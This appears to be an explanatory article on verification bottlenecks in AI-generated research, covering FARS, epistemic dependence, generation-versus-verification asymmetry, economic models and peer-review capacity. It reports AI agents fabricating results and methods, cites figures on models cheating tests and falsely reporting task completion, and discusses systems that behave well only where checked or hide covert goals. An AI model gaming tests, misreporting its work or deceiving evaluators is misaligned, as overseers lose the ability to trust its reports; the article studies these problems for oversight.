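# Verification bottlenecks when AI-generated research and advice outpace expert review

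## What it means to verify a claim, and the argument that checking is now the bottleneck

To verify a claim in research or professional advice is to establish whether the evidence, method and reasoning behind it support it. Most readers leave that work to specialists such as referees, auditors and replication teams. AI systems can now write complete papers, proofs and policy analyses faster than specialists can check them. Some researchers call the resulting shortage a verification bottleneck, meaning that the production of knowledge is now limited by checking results rather than writing them up.

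A system called FARS shows the shortage on a small scale. Its developer, Analemma, ran it for 417 hours, during which software agents chose machine-learning hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote manuscripts without human intervention. They produced 166 papers at about $1,120 each. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 583 people answered an open call for volunteer reviewers, the developers selected 88, and 55 of those submitted at least one review. They reviewed 140 of the papers. The other 26 appeared on the same public page but received no reviews.

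Those 26 papers may well be *plausible*, meaning that they have the surface features of sound work, such as a stated hypothesis, tables, references and a confident discussion. It is unknown whether they are *valid*, meaning that their claims follow from their evidence and reasoning. The reviewed papers give some reason for doubt. On a four-point scale, reviewers gave them an average of 2.46 for presentation and 2.15 for soundness. That gap is modest, but 44% of the reviews described at least one integrity problem. Twenty-one reviews described fabricated results, and 22 described methods or baselines the system had made up.

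To find such faults, the reviewers had to compare each manuscript with its code, experiment logs and raw output. *Verification cost* is the expert time, money and computing needed to decide whether one claim is valid. *Review capacity* is the amount of competent checking a community can do in a given period. For FARS, it was 282 usable reviews in about three weeks. In *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, Zong and Zhang (2026) call the accumulation of unchecked claims in circulation *verification debt*.

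### What counts as verifying

Peer review is a procedure for deciding what to publish. A referee may verify some claims along the way, but also judges clarity, importance and fit with the journal, and can recommend acceptance without rechecking any derivations. An article can even be approved without being verified. At JAPS, a political science journal with AI-generated articles, a human editor, Aengus Bridgman of McGill University, approves every publication decision. Yet the journal warns on its *Ethics & AI Disclosure* page that "no human researcher has verified the analytical choices or interpretive judgments".

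Proofreading corrects wording, so a perfectly proofread paper can still be invalid. Fact-checking compares individual statements with their sources, so it will catch a reference to a study that does not exist but will usually miss a badly chosen comparison group. Replication comes closer to verification because it tests a finding again on independently gathered evidence, but it does not settle whether the original study was sound. A careful study can fail to replicate because of chance in the original sample, and a flawed one can replicate if the second team repeats the flaw.

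Zong and Zhang rank such activities by depth. Checking one citation or one step of a theorem ranks near the bottom. Auditing the method, running the released code, reproducing the analysis with substantially the same data and procedure, and independently replicating the study rank higher. Each supports only a limited conclusion. For example, running the code can show that it produces the printed numbers, but not whether those numbers bear on the claim. Readers therefore learn little from the word "verified" unless they also know what someone checked and how deeply.

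Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, separates validity from novelty (whether the field already knows the result) and significance (whether the result matters, and to whom). A reviewer can often form a first opinion on novelty and significance from the abstract, a figure and a general sense of the field, because both depend largely on facts outside the paper. Validity depends on the paper's own argument, so a reviewer has to find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, identify unstated assumptions, and test whether the evidence is strong enough to support the claims.

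Ma argues that much of this labour arises because arguments are written as prose. An author has in mind something like a network of claims and supports, but writes it as linear text. The first reviewer must rebuild the network from that text, and every later reviewer must do so again because nobody records the reconstruction.

### Epistemic dependence

No expert could do this for everything he or she believes. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asked how a person can rationally believe a proposition without having evidence for it. Hardwig's answer was that B can have good reasons to believe *p* by having good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. B's reasons concern A, and in particular whether A has carried out the necessary inquiry, so they do not strengthen the case for *p* itself. B can lengthen the chain by relying on C's opinion of A, but it has to end with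 someone who has the evidence.

Experts, like laymen, rely on claims they have not checked themselves. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics article with 99 authors, which reported measurements of short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the teams then went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a given number in the article. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory as the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Other research involves the same dependence to a lesser degree. Most footnotes that cite earlier work are appeals to authority, and scientists seldom repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it looks wrong.

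Hardwig left open whether a person can know something "vicariously", without the evidence, or whether only the community as a whole knows it in such cases. The sequel, "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), developed the first view and treated trust between researchers, along with evidence, as part of the foundation of knowledge. In *Trust in Science*, Rolin draws on that paper to explain that scientists rely on this trust because gathering and analysing the evidence often takes more time or money than any one of them has.

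Scientists routinely relied on unchecked work long before language models existed, and they still do. Anyone who argues that AI has created a verification problem therefore has to show that the grounds for relying on others have changed.

### The labour of writing as a filter

B's reason for thinking that A did the inquiry may have changed. A finished paper used to be part of that reason, because writing one took data, analysis, revision and years of training, and few people would do all that with nothing to report. Ma calls authorship a costly signal of seriousness, and argues that peer review, citation and journal prestige all developed when the effort of writing a paper had already screened out much unreliable work. Fraud and carelessness still got through, and presumably some good work never got written because its author lacked the time. But this screening happened before peer review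 and required no work from referees.

In a finance experiment, Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov identified more than 30,000 potential signals of future stock returns in corporate accounting data, according to Penn State's *AI can mass produce finance research papers*. They tested the signals statistically and then had language models write up the results. The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Finance Scholarship* (2026) describes how the models produced several complete papers for the same finding, each with a different theory to explain it and citations to support that theory. The statistical pattern may be real, but the theories were invented afterwards to fit it, and a reader who saw only one of the papers couldn't tell. Economists already engaged in this bad practice, known as HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), but inventing a theory and searching the literature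 for support took effort, which limited how often they did it.

### The argument in five premises

Ma, Zong and Zhang, and the abstract of *The Verification Bottleneck* each give parts of the following argument.

1. Producing plausible work has become cheap.
2. Checking it has not become cheap to the same degree.
3. Review capacity cannot grow to match the volume.
4. People use unchecked claims anyway.
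5. Some of those claims return to the sources that people and models learn from.

Therefore the share of relied-on claims that are sound will fall, unless checking itself, or the institutions that organise it, change.

According to Ma, trouble starts when the effort needed to verify each paper, multiplied by the number of papers, exceeds what the community can supply. Past that point, the system filters less even if referees are as conscientious as ever. *The Verification Bottleneck* uses the term "epistemic pollution" for the feared end state, in which nobody can tell valid claims from invalid ones.

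### Who disputes which premise

The safest premise seems to be that AI can produce papers with little effort. Besides FARS, there is Project APE at the University of Zurich, which generates evaluations of public policies. Big Muddy Blog's *An end-to-end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) reports that the project had 264 papers in February 2026, judged by a language model, with human evaluation still being planned. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* later reported 651. People disagree about how good such work is and whether the surge will last. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two specialists reviewed agents' attempts at research the specialists had already written papers on. They scored the attempts 2 and 1 out of 6 and complained that the prose hid what the agents had done. Work like this is hardly plausible to a specialist, but the two reviewers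 still had to read it closely. In *Reflections on Vibe Researching*, the economist Joshua Gans describes pursuing weaker ideas than usual after leaving other people out of the research process, and finding that journal review exposed them. Gans grants that journals may face a short-term surge but predicts that the quantity of research will barely change in the end, because human judgement will remain the scarce resource.

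The size of past efforts suggests that checking still takes a lot of work. Reproducing 110 social science papers took 347 researchers, according to *PaperRepro* (2026), which argues for automating the job. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) concludes that AI systems are better at producing research than at verifying it. Economists who have used AI tools to check papers are more divided. In an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026), Ben Golub reports that the reviewing tool Refine, which he helped create, found problems in at least a third of papers that had already been refereed at top journals. These problems may range from a slip in notation to a broken theorem. Alexis Akira Toda tested several models on four published theory papers with known errors. According to the abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current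 AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), no model located a true error without substantial human guidance, but Toda thinks a competent person working with a frontier model could outperform current peer review.

Dividing the labour differently may also save expert time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that finding an error requires searching a whole solution, whereas confirming a proposed error requires examining only one spot. If so, a machine could search for errors and leave the expert to confirm them. A confirmed error shows that the solution fails, but a search that finds no errors is much weaker evidence that the solution is correct.

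Whether review capacity can grow depends on who counts as a reviewer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer whose verdicts matched the decisions of a leading machine learning conference with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) of 69%, against 66% for humans. If machine reviews are as good as that suggests, capacity can grow with computing power and the third premise fails. But conference decisions mix validity with novelty and taste, so matching them is weak evidence that a reviewer can detect invalid work. On the FARS papers, an automated reviewer gave a mean score of 5.00 out of 10, while the human panel gave 3.23. Zong and Zhang hold that people must answer for what enters science's shared record, an objection that better benchmark results would not remove. Ma replies to optimists that even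 if the best systems become reliable, paper mills can keep using worse ones as long as plausible output earns rewards.

Few people deny that unchecked claims get used. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports that South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 after readers found that at least six of its 67 sources did not exist. Officials do dispute how much such errors matter. When journalists found nonexistent studies in a White House report on children's health in 2025, the press secretary called them "formatting issues". A nonexistent source shows that nobody checked the reference, though the claim it was cited for may still be true. It is still unclear how many unchecked claims reappear in later texts and training data, and how they affect the models that learn from them.

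Even someone who grants all five premises can resist the conclusion, because it needs a further assumption. Let *u* be the share of relied-on claims that nobody has checked, *a* the fraction of those that are valid, and *b* the fraction of valid claims among the checked ones. The sound share of the whole is then

*S* = *u*·*a* + (1 − *u*)·*b*.

If *a* and *b* are fixed, more unchecked work lowers *S* only if *a* is smaller than *b*. Suppose, with invented figures, that *b* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.6. If *u* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, *S* drops from 0.84 to 0.75. If AI systems also improve so that *a* reaches 0.85, *S* instead rises from 0.84 to 0.875, even though half of all claims go unchecked.

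Menkveld (2026) found something like this improvement when comparing estimates from AI analysts with those from human research teams in a large finance project. The human estimates had a tail of absurd values, beyond −100,000%, which the AI estimates lacked. Removing wild errors is a gain, but it does not show that the remaining estimates are right, since analyses can cluster tightly around a shared mistake. Measuring *a* requires checking a sample of unchecked work. The FARS reviews come close to doing that, but reviewers picked papers to suit their own research areas and interests, so the 26 papers they left out may differ from the 140 they chose.

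## Whether checking a claim is easier than producing it

The second premise, that AI has reduced the effort of producing claims more than the effort of checking them, seems to conflict with the fact that many problems take far longer to solve than their solutions take to check. Cook (2024) gives a standard example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Suppose someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and publishes only the product. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but anyone with a proposed pair can multiply them and compare the result in a split second. Cook applies the point to generative AI, which can be useful even if it is often wrong, provided its users can easily recognise a right answer.

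NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Nobody has proved that any of these problems can't also be solved quickly, but most researchers believe that some can't (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes many trials to solve but almost no effort to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to code, but it doesn't take long to see whether the site works.

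Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, hope to use this asymmetry to supervise systems whose work is too complex to review directly. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike presents the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and considers a language model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to evaluate the code because they are bad at finding all the bugs. But if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can judge whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

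The example supports a narrower claim. Someone who wants to rely on the code needs to know that it has no serious bugs, which is a claim about every line and every input.

### The case against

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the general principle. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess at where the two disagree is that Paul Christiano, who has long worked on supervising AI, thinks verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense. If so, delegation should work almost everywhere, because a person could give a problem to someone else, or to an AI, and check the result. Wentworth's counterexamples are the goods around an ordinary house. The owner could have inspected each one before buying it, but would have missed flaws that only a specialist would know to look for.

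Computability theory shows that checking can be harder than producing. Writing a program that eventually halts is trivial, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Factoring doesn't show that checking is easier in general, because it belongs to a class of problems defined by how easily their solutions can be checked. Producers can also stay within methods they understand, while checkers have to deal with whatever they receive.

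A buyer could respond by rejecting anything hard to follow and asking for another version. That should work when the supplier is merely clumsy, but it is less reliable when the supplier has an incentive to produce whatever passes inspection, or when developers have trained an AI system on people's approval, because both conditions favor flaws that inspection misses.

Both sides may be right about their own examples, but the second premise doesn't depend on which side is right, because it concerns a change in how much human time checking takes relative to production. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analysis takes an economist 200 hours to write and a colleague 20 hours to check. If an AI system can then produce such an analysis with a few minutes of someone's attention, checking takes up most of the human time, even though it still takes 20 hours. The premise fails only if those 20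 hours shrink too, which depends on the kind of test the claim allows.

### What test each kind of claim allows

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) follows Leike in placing research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success and answers that experts reliably agree on, while fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since anyone can see, for example, whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

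Formal proofs are the clearest example of research claims that are easier to check than to produce. Once someone has written a proof in a language such as Lean, a program checks each step, and nobody needs to know how the author found it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about.

Software tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, so a site can work perfectly in a trial and still have a security hole. In principle, a programmer can write a complete specification and prove that the code meets it, but writing the specification is often about as hard as writing the code. Passing a test is also weaker evidence that code works when whoever produced the code was aiming to pass the test. Bowkis and colleagues cite AI developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time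 by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples.

A reader who has the data and code can confirm the printed numbers for a statistical result fairly quickly. It takes much longer to judge whether the sample suits the question, or how many other analyses the author tried first. Rerunning the code for the mass-produced finance papers would probably reproduce their numbers, even though their theories were invented.

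If the only real way to test a claim is to repeat the experiment, checking it takes about as much work as producing it. It can take more if the second team must first acquire the equipment and skills. Computing helps little when the experiment involves growing cells or following patients for five years. Machine-learning research has less of this problem. Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that its experiments run at computer speed and give researchers unusually good access to what they are studying.

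A forecast takes almost no effort to make or to check after the event. But people need to decide whether to rely on it before the event, when there is no outcome to check it against. Even afterwards, one outcome is weak evidence of whether a 70% probability was well judged, so the checker needs a long record of forecasts from the same source.

Strategic and philosophical arguments come last in the ranking, since people can evaluate them only by thinking and arguing about them. Carlsmith calls this work "conceptual research" and considers humanity's record of evaluating it weak, given how widespread and persistent the disagreements are. The label depends on how the work can be tested, regardless of how much thought it took. Carlsmith excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, though it was a conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Claims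 can move up the ranking when new tests become possible. Researchers once discussed deceptive AI systems almost entirely in theory, but they can now run experiments on some of the same hypotheses.

The ranking also helps explain where AI improves fastest. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers, so it works best where a computer can easily recognise them. Wei thinks this is why the asymmetry has become so important. Rapid progress on proofs and code is therefore weak evidence of similar progress on strategy, which has no comparable reward to train on.

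### Research that agents ran themselves

AI-run research combines several kinds of claim, and a reader can easily mistake success on one kind for success on the rest. The two agent-written papers that specialists scored 2 and 1 out of 6 are an example. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the evaluators gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference submissions to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the structure and controllability of language models' personas. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble a tabular model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing time for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original submissions rejected both results.

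The agents did well on tasks where a computer could check for success or failure. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. When a replication briefly seemed to overturn one agent's finding, the agent checked the statistics and found the mistake. The evaluators found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data.

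The papers drew conclusions that their results didn't support. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". A reviewer who only reran the code would have confirmed the numbers and missed the flaw.

The experiment also gives some support to Leike's principle. Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in fifteen rounds of revision this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that human experts later raised, including that the agent had hand-picked its examples. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient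 outside reviewing tool that recommended accepting early drafts. The evaluators conclude that models seem better at judging research than at producing it, but they acknowledge that the evidence is seriously limited because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Grading each paper in depth took experts days, so the evaluators could study only two. The graders had also spent months on the same questions beforehand, so they had already done much of the work needed to produce the research themselves. The grading was not blind, and the graders may have preferred their own approach to the agent's. A second run of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the same failures, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

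Readers of the two rejected papers needed an expert to tell them that the conclusions went too far. If the task had been to beat a known score, readers could have compared the agents' claims with the measured result themselves.

### Trusting an output and trusting the process behind it

People who cannot check a piece of work directly can look at how it was produced. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, as distinct from output-focused evaluation. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can study its claims or look at the reputations of the professors behind it and the review it went through. Hardwig's layman, who believes *p* because a competent person has looked into it, relies on evidence about the process.

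Most judgements mix the two. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Polish in a research paper has likewise become weaker evidence, because it now takes so little work to produce.

Researchers usually have good reason to think that a human colleague was trying to get things right, but they know less about why an AI system produced a given answer. Carlsmith suggests learning more about this by studying how systems generalise. For example, if people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results on level 2 are some evidence that the system will also do well on level 3. This inference fails if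 the system deliberately behaves well only where people can check.

Outsiders often have only process evidence about AI companies as well. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), at least on tasks that are easy to measure. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so readers must decide how far to trust METR.

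The question matters for alignment research because AI companies may want AI systems to do much of it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the experimental part, which people can evaluate much as they evaluate biology or physics. They could then use large amounts of automated experimental work to improve how they judge the conceptual part. For instance, they could have one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and test which forms of debate lead an uninformed judge to the truth. Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help, since companies that want to automate other sciences face similar evaluation problems.

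Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that people can separate the experimental part so cleanly. They focus on the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not covertly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can safely measure that by deploying the system and waiting, so researchers have to run substitute tests and judge how far the results bear on whether the system has covert goals. That judgment is fuzzy even when every experiment is sound.

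Combining the tests adds another source of error, because their misses may not be independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three tests misses a dangerous system 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss it 0.1% of the time. If the tests always miss the same systems, all three miss it 10% of the time. An assessment could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred even if each test's miss rate is correct.

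Bowkis and colleagues also expect the errors in AI-produced research to be harder for people to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Some mistakes will be unlike those humans make. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for deceptive behaviour, and a reviewer might not think to check file names. Bowkis and colleagues grant that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch, so this is mainly a prediction about more capable systems.

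Science has usually recovered from undetected errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, a company could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Carlsmith shares this concern and accepts that assembling a safety case is partly conceptual work. The remaining disagreement is over how much new conceptual work it requires, and whether people could do most of that themselves.

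### Why each reader pays again

Ma observes that each referee, reader or AI system has to rebuild a paper's argument from its prose, so the total time spent checking multiplies. If one check takes time *v* and *r* parties each do their own, the total is *r*·*v*. In the invented example above, ten separate 20-hour checks take as long as the economist spent writing the analysis. Anything that makes the check shorter saves time for everyone who performs it.

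Prose makes *v* larger because it leaves things out. Listing every assumption would be tedious, so authors don't. At most, they use a transitional phrase to show that one claim depends on another. They may admit a limitation in one paragraph and ignore it when they restate the claim it weakens. Ma adds that an AI system can write a fluent paper when nobody has worked out the underlying argument, so the reviewer ends up looking for an argument that doesn't exist.

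Ma therefore proposes that authors record the structure of their arguments alongside the paper. This could help most with long theoretical or interpretive arguments, which reviewers spend much of their time reconstructing. It would help less where reviewers need to rerun an experiment, and Ma concedes that reproduction needs other remedies. Ma also acknowledges that the reduction in reviewing time is still a hypothesis. Papers were just as hard to take apart before language models existed, so their form explains why checking already took a lot of work. The ratio of checking effort to production effort has risen recently because papers have become easier to produce.

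### A model of the two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the imbalance to the whole economy. They order tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and compare two costs for each task *i*. In the simpler version of the model, the cost to automate and the cost to verify are

*c*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) = *i* / *K* and *c*<sub>H</sub>(*i*) = *w* · *t*(*i*) / *S*.

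Here *K* is computing power combined with reusable knowledge, and *w* is the wage. The feedback time *t*(*i*) is how long it takes to learn the truth about a result, from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. *S* is the stock of human experience, which lets an expert anticipate a result instead of waiting for it.

Firms automate a task when the cost of automating it, *c*<sub>A</sub>, is below the wage. They can afford to check it when the cost of checking, *c*<sub>H</sub>, is below *B*, the most they are willing to spend on verification. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

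| | Affordable to check (*c*<sub>H</sub> < *B*) | Too expensive to check (*c*<sub>H</sub> ≥ *B*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate (*c*<sub>A</sub> < *w*)** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate (*c*<sub>A</sub> ≥ *w*)** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the runaway risk zone, a firm may deploy AI without checking its work because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the cost of failures.

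The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to check, or Δ*m* = *m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>H</sub>. The first share grows with computing power (*K*), equaling *wK* until it reaches 1. The second doesn't depend on *K* and rises only if experts gain experience, feedback arrives sooner, wages fall or firms spend more on checking.

The gap can understate the danger, as Catalini and colleagues recognise. If 60% of tasks are cheap to automate and 60% are affordable to check, the gap is zero. If only 30% of tasks are both, though, another 30% are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

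Catalini and colleagues also expect human experience, *S*, to decline. People gain it through time spent on routine work (*T*<sub>m</sub>) and simulated practice (*T*<sub>sim</sub>), and lose it at a rate *d*, so *S* settles at (*T*<sub>m</sub> + *T*<sub>sim</sub>)/*d*. If agents reduced routine work from 0.6 to 0.2 of people's time, and nobody practised in simulations, *S* would eventually fall to a third of its old level and the cost of checking each task would triple. In support, they cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fall is consistent with lost training, but it doesn't measure anyone's ability to check work.

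The model is useful for reasoning about which changes would widen or narrow the gap, but it doesn't estimate how wide the gap is. The core model takes the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and its plotted paths are illustrations, not fitted to data. Its main result also depends heavily on where computing power (*K*) enters. In the model, more computing power directly reduces the cost of automation, but it reduces the cost of human checking only if someone uses it to build better monitoring tools or training simulations. A reader who expects AI to shorten feedback times as fast as it automates tasks could put *K* in both equations, and then the gap would not have to widen.

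Some of the scarcity of verification comes from how Catalini and colleagues define it. Once people turn a check into a measurable routine, such as a unit test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution. Only checks that remain hard to measure still count as verification, so it is unsurprising that verification stays expensive. The time a result takes to fail in practice is also a poor guide to how much work refereeing takes. A good referee can sometimes find a fatal flaw in an afternoon, even if the failure would have taken decades to appear.

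### Whether better AI will close the gap

If computing power makes research cheap to produce, it may also make research cheap to check. In Catalini and colleagues' model, firms choose the cheaper of a human check and an AI check costing *ξ*/*K*, where *ξ* is the amount of computing the check requires. As *K* grows, the AI check becomes almost free. They argue that firms would then gain false confidence, because a checker with the same architecture and similar training data would tend to accept the producer's mistakes. They represent this penalty with a multiplier much larger than 1, but its size is an assumption, and the strength of their objection depends largely on how correlated such errors are in practice.

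The first of Ma's two replies to the objection is that paper mills can keep using worse systems. This shows that better systems for producing papers won't solve the problem, but better checkers still could. A journal with a cheap and accurate checker could run it on every submission, including those from paper mills. Ma's reply works only while checkers remain weak or expensive, or while the places that publish and reward papers don't use them.

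Ma also replies that generating and checking scale differently. A better generator lets one person produce many more papers, but someone must still apply a better checker to each paper separately, and checking a complex claim is hard to divide among parallel workers. The need to check each paper separately seems a weak reason, since copies of an AI checker can read a thousand papers at once, just as copies of a generator can write them. The difficulty of dividing the work is a stronger reason when the claim rests on a single long argument, where a flaw may lie in how the parts fit together.

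The objection is most convincing at the top of the ranking, where a proof or a data analysis contains most of what a checker needs, and much less convincing for an experiment or a forecast. A stronger model may read a clinical trial report more closely than any referee, but it can't tell from a carefully fabricated report that the patients never existed. Someone has to look at the hospital's records or run another trial, and greater skill at reading papers doesn't make either much cheaper.

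A good AI checker would also change the research it has to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* notes that developers could use a reliable judge of research to train better agents through reinforcement learning. Those agents would probably do better research, but their remaining mistakes would tend to be ones the judge misses. Its approval would therefore be weaker evidence that their papers are sound than it would be for papers by authors who had never trained against it.

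## How much expert review there is, and how it is rationed

The third premise is that review capacity cannot grow to match the volume of work. This looks false if capacity is measured in people, because the large machine-learning conferences have recruited reviewers about as fast as submissions have grown. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. For the 2025 papers it had 20,518 reviewers, overseen by 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as a year earlier, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 (Verma, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, 2026). *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running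 a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026) gives a lower count of nearly 26,000 papers and reports that each got at least two human reviews.

Review capacity depends on reviewers' competence, though, and a larger committee may be less competent on average. The NeurIPS chairs acknowledge that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that inexperienced people will handle a paper. Many of their area chairs had nominated themselves and were doing the job for the first time. The existing reviewers also lacked expertise in some of the new topics.

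Conferences found so many reviewers by having authors review. AAAI expected every author to join the reviewer pool unless something serious prevented it. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, requires each paper to nominate a qualified reviewer, and anyone submitting four or more papers has to review or help organise. Under such "reciprocal reviewing", the number of reviewers keeps up with the number of papers as long as the number of papers per author stays the same. If *P* papers come from *A* authors and each paper needs *m* reviews, the average author has to write *mP*/*A* reviews. For AAAI's 26,000 papers and roughly 70,000 authors, three reviews per paper would come to about 1.1 each, though many authors are students who aren't ready to review. If AI lets the same people write twice as many papers, each of them has to write twice as many reviews. A system that writes papers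 on its own, like FARS, also raises the number of reviews per author, because it increases *P* but hardly changes *A*.

arXiv, the server where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, can't draft reviewers this way. Its volunteer moderators only screen submissions. There are between 150 and 300 of them, according to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026). In September 2026 they and the staff received 40,363 submissions, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Shared equally, that is somewhere between 135 and 270 papers per moderator in a month.

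### How much of the growth is due to AI

Scientific publishing was growing long before ChatGPT, so the totals alone don't show what AI added. arXiv submissions grew about 10% a year between September 2016, when it received 9,869, and September 2024, when it received 20,569. Over the next two years they grew about 40% a year. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received roughly 25,000 papers in September 2026, about 15,000 fewer than it did.

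More authors could account for some of that excess, since AI is a popular field to enter. The Insider (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years. But Boboris describes a sharp rise in submissions *per author*, which an influx of new authors can't explain. Gartenberg and colleagues cite a comparison by Kusumegi and others in which authors who adopted AI posted 36% more preprints than those who did not. Productive people may be quicker to adopt new tools, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

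Some apparent surges in papers come from how people count them. The physicist Peter Woit searched arXiv for papers in theoretical high-energy physics and found 1,137 for January 2026, up from 659 a year earlier. A reader pointed out that the search might be using the date of each paper's latest revision. By original submission date, the count rose from 544 to 617, or 13%, as Woit explains in *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026).

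A surge of papers can also come from a template. Peter Degen traced a run of formulaic papers based on the Global Burden of Disease dataset, a public collection of estimates of illness and death by cause, place and year. Anyone with such a dataset can produce a new paper by keeping the analysis and wording and changing the disease or country. A referee who checks the numbers may find that they all match the dataset. Judging whether the paper adds anything to the dataset is harder, and a referee who sees only one paper in the series is badly placed to do it.

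### What one journal's editors saw

The most detailed evidence comes from the management journal *Organization Science*, whose editors could study every submission, whereas outsiders see only the papers a journal accepts. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and the 10,389 reviews that referees had entered as text (79% of all reviews).

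The editors ran each abstract and review through Pangram, a program that estimates how much AI was involved in writing a text. Its developers took particular care to train it not to label human writing as AI. As a baseline, the editors used texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Pangram scored nearly all of them as human. They also scored 230 full manuscripts section by section. Papers with heavily AI-written abstracts usually had AI text throughout, although individual papers varied a lot.

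Submissions were 42% higher in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023, a period that already includes a year of ChatGPT. Submissions with little or no AI writing fell, while every category with more AI writing grew. By February 2026 most abstracts showed some AI use. Readability on the Flesch scale, which is based on word and sentence length, fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. AI-written abstracts also had more jargon, but they were more specific and used the passive less often.

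The editors turned away many more of the papers that relied heavily on AI. The figures below cover first submissions after ChatGPT's release. "Desk rejected" means an editor refused the paper without sending it to referees.

| AI score of abstract | Manuscripts | Desk rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
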